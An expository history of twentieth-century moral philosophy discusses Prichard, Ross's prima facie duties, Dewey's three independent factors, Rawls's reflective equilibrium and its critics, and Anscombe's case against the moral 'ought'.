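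Prichard thought that if instead the act itself is good, its goodness must lie in its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the proof is circular, because we must already know that the act is a duty before we can see that it is good. If the motive is a kind desire, its goodness can't create a duty, because nobody can have a duty to act from a particular desire.

Prichard concluded that the sense of obligation is "absolutely underivative or immediate". We may still need more facts before we feel an obligation. I may not see that I should give someone a present until I remember that he once did me a kindness, or that a story is wrong to tell until I realise that it will hurt someone in the room. On his view, once I know the facts, I need no further argument. He thought that someone who doubts that we ought to repay debts should imagine owing one, just as someone who doubts that 7 × 4 =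 28 should do the sum again.

This is a strong argument against trying to justify morality by its rewards. It is weaker against utilitarianism, because a utilitarian can start from the principle that people ought to bring about as much good as they can, without claiming that whatever is good ought to exist. That principle is already about actions, and Sidgwick had defended a version of it as self-evident. Prichard argued that we can't derive duties from something other than duties, which leaves open whether many duties derive from one. He offered little support for the claim that there are several independent duties, except to say that the idea of a single obligation is "palpably contrary to fact".

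His two kinds of answer also leave out other possible answers. A contractualist would say that breaking the promise violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject, an answer that appeals neither to the driver's happiness nor to the goodness of anything. And a philosopher can look for what right acts have in common without trying to reassure anyone who doubts that they should do them.

In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2014) considers Prichard central to the history of ethics, although other philosophers from Sidgwick to A. C. Ewing shared his most important views. Hurka thinks Prichard often stated those views most forcefully and defended them best.

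### Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross (1877–1971), also at Oxford, agreed with Prichard that we know our basic duties without proof. In *The Right and the Good*, he also asked how many basic duties there are and what happens when they conflict.

Ross's answer depends on prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it had no other morally significant feature. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all its features together. Ross compared this with physics, where gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

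Ross apologised for the name "prima facie duty" because it wrongly suggests a kind of duty, or a first impression that may turn out to be an illusion. When the driver takes the stranger to hospital, the promise to the friend really does count against doing so. Ross therefore thought the driver should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to the friend somehow.

Ross offered a provisional list of these duties:

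- fidelity, or keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth that people make by entering into conversation;
- reparation for one's own past wrongs;
- gratitude for what others have done for one;
- justice, in the sense of making happiness match merit;
- beneficence, or improving the virtue, intelligence or pleasure of others;
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

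Many familiar duties are combinations of these. Ross thought that people should obey their country's laws partly out of gratitude for its benefits, partly because living there implies a promise to obey, and partly because laws serve the general good. If a government does its citizens no good, the last reason no longer applies.

Ross thought the principles on the list were self-evident, though not from birth. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. Similarly, a person first sees that a particular promise counts in favour of an act and later sees that any promise does.

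Verdicts about what to do in a particular case are never certain in this way. Ross gave two reasons. Any act will probably help some people and harm others in ways the agent can't foresee, and even someone who knew all the effects would have no principle for combining the considerations into a verdict. Ross compared this to judging the overall beauty of a poem, which nobody calculates from a list of its merits and defects.

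So a driver with conflicting duties should study the situation as fully as possible and form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. Ross found no general rules for this, though he thought promises, reparation and gratitude usually carry a great deal of weight, and that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help. He quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. He also saw "much truth" in describing the right act as a fortunate one, since nobody can be sure of having found it.

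### Why one extra unit of good is not enough

Ross aimed his main argument at Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Hedonistic utilitarianism combines this view with the claim that pleasure is the only good, so refuting Moore's view would refute hedonistic utilitarianism too.

Ross read Moore as thinking we can see immediately that right acts always produce the most good. Moore did not claim to prove this, so Ross needed only to show that it is not self-evident. His promise example does this, since few people find it obvious that someone should break a promise worth 1,000 units of good to A because B, a third party, would gain 1,001.

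Two variations show that the difference does not depend on who A and B are. In the first, I have promised A a service worth 1,000 units, but I could instead do something else for A worth 1,001. Ross thought that I should still keep the promise. In the second, I have made no promise, and A is a very good person and B a very bad one. Ross did not think it self-evident that B should have the larger benefit.

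Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking it weakens that trust. If the gain in trust is worth *x* units and the loss is worth *y*, the comparison is between 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*. If *x* is 20 and *y* is 30, keeping the promise produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 971, so a utilitarian would keep it.

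Ross answered that however large *x* and *y* are, some benefit to B is large enough to make up for both and leave a little over. With the same values for trust, suppose that B would receive 1,051 units. Breaking the promise produces 1,051 − 30 = 1,021, one more than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to break it. Ross doubted that anyone thinks about promises like this. He also imagined two men dying together with nobody else present. If one has made the other a promise, breaking it can't affect public confidence in promises, but most people would not say that the duty to keep it has gone.

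Moore's principle did not seem self-evident to Ross, and he knew of no attempt to deduce it, so he considered whether evidence could establish it. An investigator would have to take many acts that we judge right and trace their consequences into an endless future. Ross pointed out that no utilitarian had tried even the limited part of this inquiry that is possible.

A utilitarian can accept the arithmetic and still distrust people's reaction to it. People learned about promises in a world where breaking one nearly always reduces trust, so they may remain reluctant even when an example stipulates that no trust is lost. Ross would answer that such convictions are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of science, and that we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. He reported that he had made "a very genuine attempt" to give up the belief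 that promises bind independently of their results and had failed. But Sidgwick had reflected just as carefully and concluded that the rule about promises did need a justification. By Sidgwick's own test, such a disagreement should leave both men neutral for the moment.

Readers can share Ross's reaction to the example without becoming pluralists. The example counts against the principle that we should always maximise the good, but not against single principles of other kinds. A Kantian or a contractualist can explain why the promise outweighs one extra unit of good. Ross needs separate arguments against them, and against Kant he argues that it is sometimes right to break a promise to relieve distress.

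Ross thought that results matter. He held that when we have no special obligation, such as a promise or a debt of gratitude, we ought to do whatever produces the most good.

### Is the list a heap?

Prichard expected readers to complain that the obligations he described formed "an unrelated chaos". He replied that the qualities we think good, such as courage, humility and an interest in knowledge, are just as unrelated, and nobody objects to that. Ross's critics similarly complained that his list of duties seemed to have no principle behind it, and so no way to settle what belongs on it. Ross replied that he had found the duties by reflecting on what we really think, which is also how Moore found his list of good things. He saw no reason to assume in advance that every right act is right for the same reason, and he valued accuracy over "a hastily reached simplicity".

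McNaughton, in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996), argues that critics have not read Ross carefully enough. Like utilitarians, Ross simplified ordinary morality, but he reduced it to a few principles instead of one. He argued that justice and self-improvement come under the duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five basic duties: beneficence, non-maleficence, fidelity, gratitude and reparation. A critic could shorten this list by showing that one of the five derives from another, or lengthen it by finding a duty that derives from none of them.

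McNaughton's discussion of lying is an example of such an argument. Ross thought lying wrong because it usually injures someone and breaks the implicit promise to tell the truth. When a parent plays the card game Cheat with children, everyone has agreed to lie and nobody suffers, so there is no moral reason against lying. Lying therefore does not belong on the list in its own right. McNaughton adds that nobody calls Euclid's geometry a heap, although none of its five axioms derives from the others.

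Another objection is that Ross does not rank the duties, so his theory does not help when they conflict. Ross replied that Moore's theory has the same gap. Moore counted both knowledge and pleasure as good, and someone choosing between them can only form an opinion about which is better. This reply does not answer hedonists, who recognise only one good. Ross's reply to them was that an act has so many effects on pleasure that their claim to have a readily applicable test is an illusion. But a hedonist can at least say what would make the answer correct, even when nobody can work it out. Ross has no comparable explanation of why one duty outweighs another in a given case.

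McNaughton thinks that separate duties guide people better than this suggests, even without a ranking. For example, they can explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save another. The death and the rescue roughly cancel out, so beneficence does not favour either option, and the duty not to harm decides. When the benefit is larger than the loss, it must exceed the loss by enough to outweigh the duty not to harm as well.

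Some of Ross's remarks suggest that certain duties are also weightier by nature, so that no amount of good could justify breaking the most solemn promises. McNaughton does not find this attractive for promises, but he thinks it plausible that no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child. A theory in which every duty is prima facie would then contain something close to an absolute prohibition.

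These replies deal well with the charge that Ross had no system, but less well with the complaint about guidance, because they settle the clear cases and leave the close ones to judgement. If a driver is choosing between giving a promised lift and providing a moderately larger benefit to a stranger, Ross tells the driver which facts matter but not how much weight to give each.

### Later pluralists who reject Ross's version

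According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross's moral philosophy seemed to suffer from criticism in the middle and late twentieth century, but interest in it has since revived. Some philosophers who returned to it wanted to give it more structure. McNaughton reports Robert Audi's suggestion that people could know Ross's duties directly and also infer them from a deeper theory, perhaps one like Kant's. A pluralist who accepts this has to explain in what sense the duties are still distinct.

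Other pluralists think Ross kept too much of the traditional picture, because his principles are all principles of duty and he claimed to know them as he knew mathematics. Fesmire (2018), in *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism*, describes Bernard Williams, Charles Taylor, Nel Noddings and Kwame Anthony Appiah as "strong" pluralists, who hold that theories with one supreme value leave out the tensions in real situations. Williams objected to the assumption that only another obligation can outweigh an obligation. In Ross's account of the accident, relieving distress can outweigh the promise only as a rival duty, whereas Williams thought people can reasonably break a minor promise for something important that is not an obligation. Taylor argued that people also live by ideals such as personal integrity, which do not bind everyone as duties do.

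Thomas Nagel later also traced moral conflict to several sources of value, and particularists denied that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Nagel and the particularists agree with Ross that there is no single basic principle, so one can reject his list of duties without returning to utilitarianism.

### Dewey's lecture in Paris

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) presented a different kind of pluralism in the same year as Ross, in a lecture to the French Philosophical Society in Paris on 7 November 1930, "Three Independent Factors in Morals". Fesmire (2020), in *Dewey's Independent Factors in Moral Action*, traces its ideas to a course that Dewey taught at Columbia University in 1926. In a 1908 textbook, Dewey had held what he later called a "socialized utilitarianism". The lecture was published in French, and the first English version, translated back from the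 French, appeared in 1966.

Dewey complained that moral theories all explain moral life by a single principle. If they are right, moral conflict is only apparent. Someone may not know which act is good or right, but the answer already exists, like the answer to a problem in an arithmetic book. Dewey thought that real moral situations are uncertain in themselves, because they contain at least three factors that have different origins and can conflict.

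The first factor is **aspiration**. People learn that getting what they want can turn out badly, so they start to compare desires and look further ahead. In this way they form the idea of the *good*, meaning what would still satisfy them on a longer view. Dewey connected theories of the good with the small Greek city, whose citizens could think of laws as part of a common plan.

Obligation comes from living with others, who make demands on us whether or not we want to meet them. Over time some of these demands develop into a recognised system of rights for the people who make them and duties for the people who have to meet them. This is the origin of the idea of the *right*. Dewey thought it became central under the Roman Empire, which governed many different peoples by law.

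The remaining factor is social approval, or **approbation**. People praise and blame one another's conduct without first asking what the conduct will achieve or whether a rule requires it. The traits they generally praise are the original virtues. The British moralists David Hume and Adam Smith built their theories on this praise and blame and asked which reactions an informed and impartial spectator would share.

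Dewey argued that each tradition takes one factor as basic and derives the others from it. A theorist of the good calls an act right because it leads to something good. A Kantian calls a trait virtuous because it fits what duty requires, and a follower of Hume calls an act a duty because people naturally approve of the character behind it.

Fesmire shows that Dewey considered utilitarianism only partly a theory of the good. In Dewey's view, utilitarians took from Hume and Smith the idea that people approve of conduct that serves the general welfare, and combined it with Bentham's claim that each person's own pleasure is the good. Dewey preferred John Stuart Mill to Bentham because Mill cared more about cultivating character than about adding up pleasures, even though this made his theory less consistent.

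The driver may badly want to get the friend to the interview, since both have hoped for the job for months. The stranger's need makes a demand that the driver never agreed to. Most people would also think badly of anyone who drove past. The demand and the approval both favour the stranger in this case, but they can conflict. Neighbours may praise a man's loyalty when he lies to the police for his brother, though the law still demands honesty from him.

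### Theories as instruments

Dewey put these ideas into the 1932 edition of *Ethics*, a textbook he wrote with James H. Tufts. Rather than ask students to decide which theory is true, he aimed to find "what factors of permanent value each group contributes" to moral reflection, as quoted in *Utilitarianism and Dewey's "Three Independent Factors in Morals"* (Axtell, 2008). He wanted people to use each theory to notice facts about a situation that the others make easy to miss, without combining the theories into an eclectic mixture.

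One of Dewey's examples is a loyal citizen whose country is fighting a war that her religion forbids. Under a theory of the good, she would consider what the war will achieve and what will happen if she refuses to take part. Under theories of duty, she would ask what her country and her church may each legitimately demand. She can also ask what sort of person she would become by fighting or by refusing. She still has no formula for deciding, so she has to find a course of action that does as much justice as possible to all these considerations, and revise her judgement if it works out badly. Dewey contrasted her with a bank employee tempted to embezzle, who struggles but has little to think about because one option is plainly wrong.

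Fesmire's *Ethics reconstructed* (2015) applies this to hunting. A utilitarian asks whether the hunter's enjoyment can outweigh an animal's interest in staying alive. A defender of animal rights asks whether some animals have rights that no benefit can override. A virtue ethicist asks what hunting does to the hunter's character, and an environmental philosopher may ask whether a forest needs fewer deer. Fesmire compares each theory to a flat map of a landscape with many dimensions. The map is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for the landscape.

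Dewey's proposal is about method, and a utilitarian could adopt it to avoid overlooking consequences. It leaves open which facts matter. A theory of duty that helps the citizen notice her country's claims is useful only if those claims count for something, and Ross's list tried to state what does count. Dewey also has to say what makes one resolution of a conflict better than another, since a tool can't be good or bad without a purpose. Fesmire admits that Dewey offers "no pat answer" to the question of which choices count as progress.

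Ross and Dewey agree that no theory can settle conflicts in advance, but for different reasons. Ross thought there is a fact about which duty is stronger, and that someone who knew everything would see it. We can't deduce that fact from principles, so we judge as well as we can and may be wrong. Dewey thought the uncertainty was in the situation as well as in the person facing it. The factors have "no common denominator", and the agent has to work out an answer that did not exist beforehand.

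Dewey's claim is the stronger one, and his account of origins does not establish it. Aspiration and obligation could begin in different parts of human life and still be comparable in a particular case, just as two currencies with separate histories can have an exchange rate. People do compare them, and they often agree, as they do about the bleeding stranger. Dewey could say that people create this agreement by deliberating rather than discover it, but he would then need another argument to rule out Ross's explanation, that they agree because they have seen the same fact.

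### Fesmire on moral fundamentalism

Fesmire uses Dewey's lecture against what he calls moral fundamentalism, the habit of assuming that there is one right way to formulate a moral or political problem and that one already has it. People with this habit oversimplify situations, ignore context and stop listening to the other side. Fesmire argues that moral fundamentalism logically requires monism, and that philosophers who search for a single supreme principle help make the habit respectable. In his example, university managers who allocate teaching can sometimes increase total happiness by being a little unfair, or be strictly fair and leave people unhappier. He would have the staff look together for options they might miss if they applied either principle alone, instead of asking which principle should prevail.

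Fesmire recognises that monists need not be moral fundamentalists, and writes that monistic philosophers usually believe they have much to learn from people who disagree with them. Sidgwick wanted a single consistent method but was unusually fair to his opponents. Pluralists can be dogmatic too. Ross told readers who doubted that promises bind that he could only ask them to think again. Whether belief in a single principle makes people more closed-minded is a question for psychologists, but Fesmire supports his answer mainly with philosophical argument.

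Even if he is right about the effects, a monist could answer that a true theory may be bad for people to rely on, just as many utilitarians hold that people should not deliberate as utilitarians. The argument would then give a reason to teach and discuss ethics in a pluralist way, without showing that several principles are true. Monists such as the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who joked that pluralism suffers from "multiple personality disorder", also worry that a person who moves from theory to theory may have no stable view of anything.

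### Are Dewey's three factors independent?

Fesmire explains that Dewey called the factors independent because nobody can derive one from another or translate one into another's terms without loss. Dewey still thought they were intertwined in every actual situation. In the discussion after the lecture, he admitted that he had exaggerated the differences between them to make his point.

The good and the right have the best claim to be independent. Ross's example supports this, because the person who received the promise still seems to have a claim when somebody else would benefit slightly more. But a consideration can move from one factor to the other. Fesmire tells how he once stopped his young son from picking flowers in a public garden. At first the boy obeyed an order that made no sense to him. Later he thought the rule reasonable, and later still he wanted the garden to flourish, so a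 duty had become a good he pursued for its own sake. The example shows that the good and the right are ways in which considerations affect people rather than fixed kinds of consideration. It does not reduce the right to the good, since the boy could still want a flower when the rule forbids picking one.

Dewey's explanation of why some demands deserve obedience and others are mere force raises a harder problem. He says that demands seem arbitrary unless they fit the purposes of the people who must meet them, and that a good parent or citizen sees a legitimate demand as an expression of a relationship to which they belong. If a demand gets its authority from shared purposes, it seems to depend on the good after all. Abraham Edel, who studied the development of Dewey's ethics, argued that Dewey kept the three factors separate but judged the content of each by the idea of the good. Dewey could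 reply that a relationship such as friendship creates claims directly, without anyone asking what good they do, though this is less plausible for claims made by a tax authority.

Approval looks the least independent of the three. People praise a trait for some reason. Generosity seems to earn praise because it helps others, and honesty because it respects their claims. Without such a reason, approval only reflects local custom, and Dewey himself wanted a standard that could criticise custom. The standard he found in Hume and Smith was the general welfare, which belongs to the good. Approval remains distinct in that we judge people as well as acts. We can admire someone who did the wrong thing out of kindness, and neither the results of the act nor the duty it broke will explain why.

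## 1951 to 1975: Rawls treats moral theories as rivals to be tested against judgements

Ross and Dewey both argued against utilitarianism, but neither offered an equally orderly theory in its place. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) thought this helped explain why utilitarianism had stayed dominant for so long. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition, 1999), he wrote that its critics had noticed how badly the principle of utility fitted people's moral feelings but had not built a systematic alternative, so most people ended up with utilitarianism plus a few exceptions for the cases that troubled them. Rawls wanted to build a complete rival, so he needed a way to compare the two. Sidgwick had laid out competing methods from a neutral position, but his four tests applied to single propositions, whereas Rawls proposed a test for whole theories.

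### The 1951 procedure

Rawls first described his method in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide which of several conflicting interests should prevail. He thought the objectivity of ethics depended on the answer, not on whether values exist as a special kind of thing or on what causes people's moral judgements. Philosophers who study inductive reasoning look at how careful people weigh evidence and try to state the principles behind it. Rawls proposed to study ethics the same way.

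Rawls began by describing the people whose judgements should count. A "competent judge" has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, listens to argument, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of this description, because if only people who accepted a principle counted as competent, their agreement could not support it. He also left out race and class, because he thought ideologies typically reserve moral knowledge for one group.

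Rawls used only the "considered judgements" of these people. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, have looked into the facts, have heard everyone concerned, and feel certain of the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and competent judges must generally agree about cases like it. The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral theory, because a utilitarian's calculated verdicts, for example, always agree with utilitarianism and so are no evidence for it.

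The next step is to find an "explication", a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts as the judges, case by case. It does not have to describe what the judges were thinking or what they meant by "just". Rawls offered seven principles. Under one of them, nobody may deny a claim for the sake of another unless there is good evidence that the two will seriously interfere with each other. He applied this principle to the Inquisition, which justified persecution by claiming that heretics endangered other people's salvation. No ordinary evidence supported that belief, so by this principle the persecution was unjust.

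Rawls set three tests for principles besides fitting the judgements. Competent judges should come to accept the principles freely after open discussion. The principles should help with questions that had puzzled people, such as how to justify punishment. And a principle should sometimes be convincing enough to make people give up a judgement that conflicts with it.

Rawls illustrated this last test with blame. Competent people often blame others for traits that those people could not have chosen to change. Suppose a woman despises a colleague for being timid, but also believes that nobody deserves condemnation for such traits. A friend points out that the colleague would have been timid whatever he had chosen. Rawls thought that people in her position frequently withdraw the blame and keep the principle. They can do so with more confidence if they find out what misled them, such as a mistaken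 belief that timid people could decide to be bold.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls provisionally defined moral theory as the attempt to describe our moral capacity. The description has to consist of principles, rather than just a list of judgements, and these principles, together with our knowledge of the circumstances, would lead us to the same judgements for the same reasons. Rawls compared this to grammar, where native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is well formed, but the rules that describe this ability are far more complicated than the ones they could state. An account of our sense of justice may likewise need unfamiliar ideas.

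Rawls introduced the "original position", an imaginary situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what they will want from life. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties first, and then allow economic inequalities only if these worked to everyone's advantage.

The method does not depend on the original position. According to the Harvard seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), one person can carry it out alone, roughly as follows.

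1. The person collects moral judgements of every kind, from verdicts on single cases to general rules.
2. They set aside the judgements they made while upset, uninformed, unsure, or with something to gain.
3. They propose principles that would produce the judgements that remain.
4. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one or the other, and they repeat this until everything agrees.

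Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium". It is an equilibrium because the principles and judgements agree, and it is reflective because the person knows which principles the judgements follow and where those principles come from. A new case or argument can upset the equilibrium.

A principle can also give way, as the judgement did in the example of the timid colleague. Suppose someone believes that institutions are just when they produce the greatest total satisfaction. She is also sure that religious persecution is unjust, one of Rawls's examples of a conviction that any theory has to fit, at least for now. She imagines a society in which suppressing a small sect would please the majority so much that the total rises, even after counting the sect's suffering and everyone's fear of being next, so her principle requires suppression. She looks for a bias or a factual mistake behind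 her conviction, finds none, and changes the principle by putting liberty of conscience ahead of total satisfaction. Rawls recognised that a utilitarian could reply that persecution hardly ever raises the total, but she thinks it would be unjust even if it did.

The method doesn't require her to make this choice. A committed utilitarian could go through the same steps and give up the conviction about the sect. If people should make whichever revision seems more reasonable to them, the outcome depends on who is reflecting, but if they should make the one that really is more reasonable, somebody has to explain what makes it so.

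Ross and Sidgwick would have answered that some principles are self-evident. Rawls did not claim this of any principle or conviction, and wrote that justification comes from "the mutual support of many considerations". *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* describes how he moved, after the 1951 paper, from foundationalism, the view that some beliefs support the rest without needing support themselves, to coherence. He also stopped relying on a panel of competent judges, and wrote that for the purposes of the book only the views of the reader and the author count.

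### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguished two versions of the test. In what he later called narrow equilibrium, a person considers only principles that nearly match the judgements they already hold, and resolves the small discrepancies. In wide equilibrium, the person considers every plausible theory and the arguments for each, and may change their mind completely. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at wide equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could reach it. In practice, he compared his theory with a few familiar ones.

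Rawls added that people may want to revise their judgements even when a principle fits those judgements perfectly. For example, someone might be ashamed to discover that all her views about who deserves help follow from how attractive the people are.

The philosopher Norman Daniels gave wide equilibrium its standard form in a 1979 paper, *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics*. He objected that the common picture of a moral theory, as a set of judgements plus the principles that account for them, makes it hard to justify a theory without giving the judgements some special authority. He added a third set of beliefs, background theories about matters such as what a person is and what morality is for. These theories must have some support of their own. If someone defends equality with a theory of the person that they accept only because it leads to equality, the theory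 adds nothing to the case for equality.

### The independence of moral theory

Daniels's version seems to make progress in ethics depend on first settling much of the rest of philosophy. Rawls had argued nearly the opposite in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975). He separated moral theory, which studies whole moral conceptions such as utilitarianism, from the wider subject of moral philosophy, which also includes metaethics. He held that moral theory could progress before anyone had settled questions about meaning, knowledge and moral truth.

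He had already given a reason in *A Theory of Justice*. Philosophers came to understand meaning and truth in mathematics much better after Gottlob Frege, Georg Cantor and their successors had worked out the structure of logic and set theory. Rawls thought that analysing the concepts could never have achieved this, and that ethics might develop in a similar way. Bentham and Moore both began with the meanings of moral words, whereas Rawls treated a definition as one device within a theory, to be judged along with the rest of it.

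Rawls compared theories by their structure, especially by how they connect the right and the good. Utilitarianism first defines the good without reference to the right, and then defines the right as whatever produces the most good. His own theory does not define the right this way. He thought that the idea of a morally worthy person derives from the right and the good, whereas Dewey had treated approval of character as an independent factor.

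Comparing whole theories also makes single counterexamples less important. Ross's case of the 1,001 units suggests that utilitarianism is wrong in some cases, but Rawls presumed that this was true of every existing theory. He wanted to know which theory was the best approximation overall, which depends on how the theories compare across many cases.

This makes the theories rivals, but it is less clear what they are rival accounts of. If moral theory describes our moral capacity, then utilitarianism and Kant's theory compete as two grammars of English do. In 1975 Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. But suppose one person's convictions fit utilitarianism and another's fit Kant's theory. Accurate descriptions of the two people would not conflict, just as a French grammar does not contradict an English one. The two people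 would still disagree about whether to suppress the sect, and describing their convictions does not settle whether either is correct.

Philosophers have closed this gap in different ways. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, reports that David Brink and, more tentatively, Daniels take the method to provide evidence of objective moral truth, which makes theories competing accounts of one reality. In Rawls's contract theory, by contrast, the principles people would choose in the original position determine the moral facts. A theory is then a proposal for a shared standard, and Rawls thought it had done enough if it clarified people's thinking and reduced disagreement. The method is compatible with both views, so using it does not commit anyone to believing that ethics has one true theory.

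### Singer's objection

According to Brun (2014), R. M. Hare in 1973 and Peter Singer in 1974 attacked the method soon after the book appeared. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium*, Singer asked why a moral theory should have to fit the judgements people already make. Those judgements might come from abandoned religions, distorted ideas about sex, or customs that helped a group survive in conditions that no longer exist. He argued that scientists test theories against observations, but a moral theory is meant to tell people what they ought to do and may need to correct their opinions. Singer also objected that the method would make a theory valid only relative to the person whose judgements it fitted.

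Setting aside hasty or self-interested judgements does not answer this. An eighteenth-century gentleman could have judged calmly, confidently and with no personal stake that unbelievers should not hold public office. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls by arguing that he uses only judgements that competent judges share, and that every moral argument must appeal to agreement at some point. But this defence fits the 1951 paper better than the book, and a whole society of competent judges can share a prejudice.

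Wide equilibrium offers a better reply, because the gentleman would also have to consider the arguments for toleration and the history of his own opinion. If he distrusts unbelievers because he thinks they cannot keep an oath, evidence that they do keep oaths should undermine his judgement. Hurka likewise denies in *On Normative Ethics* that starting from everyday judgements commits anyone to keeping them. People who value human pleasure can come to value animal pleasure by analogy.

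Singer made the point again in 2005. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) had found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge than when they considered cases like diverting the trolley. Singer argued that the reluctance to push evolved when people could kill only at close range. He thought it morally unimportant that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other became possible only recently. He concluded that we should not use reflective equilibrium to test theories.

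Knight reports the reply that people can add Singer's explanation to their background theories and, if it convinces them, discount the judgement about the footbridge. Singer's argument also relies on the considered judgement that it does not matter morally how long ago a way of killing became possible. He trusts this general judgement more than the one about the footbridge, and the method allows this.

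In practice, people may be bad at making such corrections. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The reply from wide equilibrium is therefore more convincing as an account of how ideal reasoners would think than of how people do.

The reply also leads to another complaint. If every criticism of the method becomes one more thing to consider within it, the method seems to amount to thinking about everything and then deciding. Singer called it "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepted much of this, but pointed out that the method still rules out treating one class of moral judgements as justified in advance, as Sidgwick did with his axioms, or excluding a class from the start, as Singer would exclude intuitions about cases.

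### When several theories fit

Rawls admitted that he did not know whether even a single person has only one equilibrium. The judgements people start with, or the order in which they reflect, might affect where they end up. Ross and a rule utilitarian can agree that the driver who has to choose between giving a promised lift and helping a bleeding stranger should help the stranger, and that a promise outweighs one extra unit of good. These judgements cannot decide between the two theories, though further cases might, unless the theories agree in every possible case.

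Simplicity might also decide between theories, but people can disagree about how much it matters. Baumberger and Brun describe a conservative pull from a person's initial commitments and a progressive pull from goals for theories in general. Two people who balance these pulls differently could settle on different theories. Reflective equilibrium is a vague method, which makes such differences hard to assess. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of an agent who adjusts commitments and a theory to each other.

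Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to trace where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither made a mistake, he thinks their views may be equally justified, and that accepting this is pluralism rather than relativism. Someone who hoped to identify ethics with one theory would then need a further reason to prefer theirs.

Knight considers a harder case, a person who starts with an unshakeable conviction that random killing is required and who might still reach a consistent equilibrium. Knight compares this person to a committed creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. The comparison is reassuring only if we can call the person's conclusions unreasonable by some standard other than their own equilibrium.

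### Why expect a theory?

The philosopher Mario Brandhorst has asked why the method should be expected to end in a theory. Rawls's comparison with grammar suggests an answer, since speakers follow complicated rules that they cannot state. But linguists have found many of those rules, whereas Rawls conceded in 1951 that nobody could yet know whether a comprehensive explication of moral judgements existed. He suggested that people might have to believe in one before they would try to find it, which is a reason to look for principles but does not show that there are any. In *A Theory of Justice* he allowed that, if people agree about which considerations matter most, it makes no practical difference whether principles underlie their agreement.

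Knight describes a version of the method that does not require principles. A person reflects on the competing theories, and their judgements, general and particular, then need only agree with one another. A utilitarian might end up with one very general judgement, and an opponent of theory with a great many particular ones.

Hurka thinks people should try to find a system anyway, because only a serious attempt can establish that there isn't one. He adds that if no principle lies behind a set of fine-grained judgements, we may have grounds to doubt them. An opponent of theory would reject this last claim, and would be just as sure that the driver should stop for the stranger even if every principle proposed to explain why had failed.

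## 1958 to the present: the case against moral theory, and its defenders

Rawls expected careful reflection to lead people towards a theory. From the late 1950s, some philosophers doubted that ethics needs one, or argued that the existing theories misrepresent it. Their view is now called anti-theory. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, accounts of the movement usually begin with a paper by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), and Bernard Williams (1929–2003) was its most influential member. The critics disagreed about much, and some of their arguments count only against utilitarianism.

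### Anscombe on "morally ought"

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe advised philosophers to stop doing moral philosophy until they understood psychological concepts such as intention, action and pleasure much better. She also thought they should give up the ideas of moral obligation, moral duty and moral wrongness, if that was psychologically possible.

Anscombe had no quarrel with the everyday "ought". A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it, and in the same plain sense a man ought not to cheat his grocer. The special moral "ought" is different because it implies an absolute verdict, like "guilty". She traced it to the Jewish, Stoic and Christian belief that God requires virtuous conduct by law, which made it sensible to speak of being bound or permitted. Later philosophers stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the vocabulary. She compared them to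 people who still call things "criminal" after criminal law and its courts had been abolished and forgotten. The word would keep its solemn tone, and a philosopher might decide that it expressed a special feeling, but it would no longer have a clear meaning.

Anscombe thought that the emphatic "ought" means nothing without a lawgiver, whereas Bentham had claimed that "ought" has meaning only in relation to utility. On her view, a utilitarian who says that we *morally ought* to maximise happiness is only adding emphasis.

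A common objection is that believers are in no better position, since they must first judge that they ought to obey God. Anscombe answered with a story about people who use the word "verdict" although they have no judges. When told that a verdict needs a law and a judge, they reply that even if there were a judge, they would have to ask whether there was a Verdict in favour of accepting his verdict. In her view, the objection likewise takes for granted the word "ought", whose meaning is in doubt.

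Anscombe advised replacing "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "unjust" or "untruthful". Aristotle had no general word for "wrong" and managed to do ethics without it. People can often tell at once whether an act is unjust, and she thought punishing someone in court for what he clearly did not do is unjust whatever the consequences. English moral philosophers since Sidgwick had all left room for such an act if enough was at stake. She invented the word "consequentialism" for their outlook and included even Ross, because he allowed that the national interest could outweigh an innocent person's claim not to be condemned. She considered the dispute between Moore and Ross over promises trifling by comparison.

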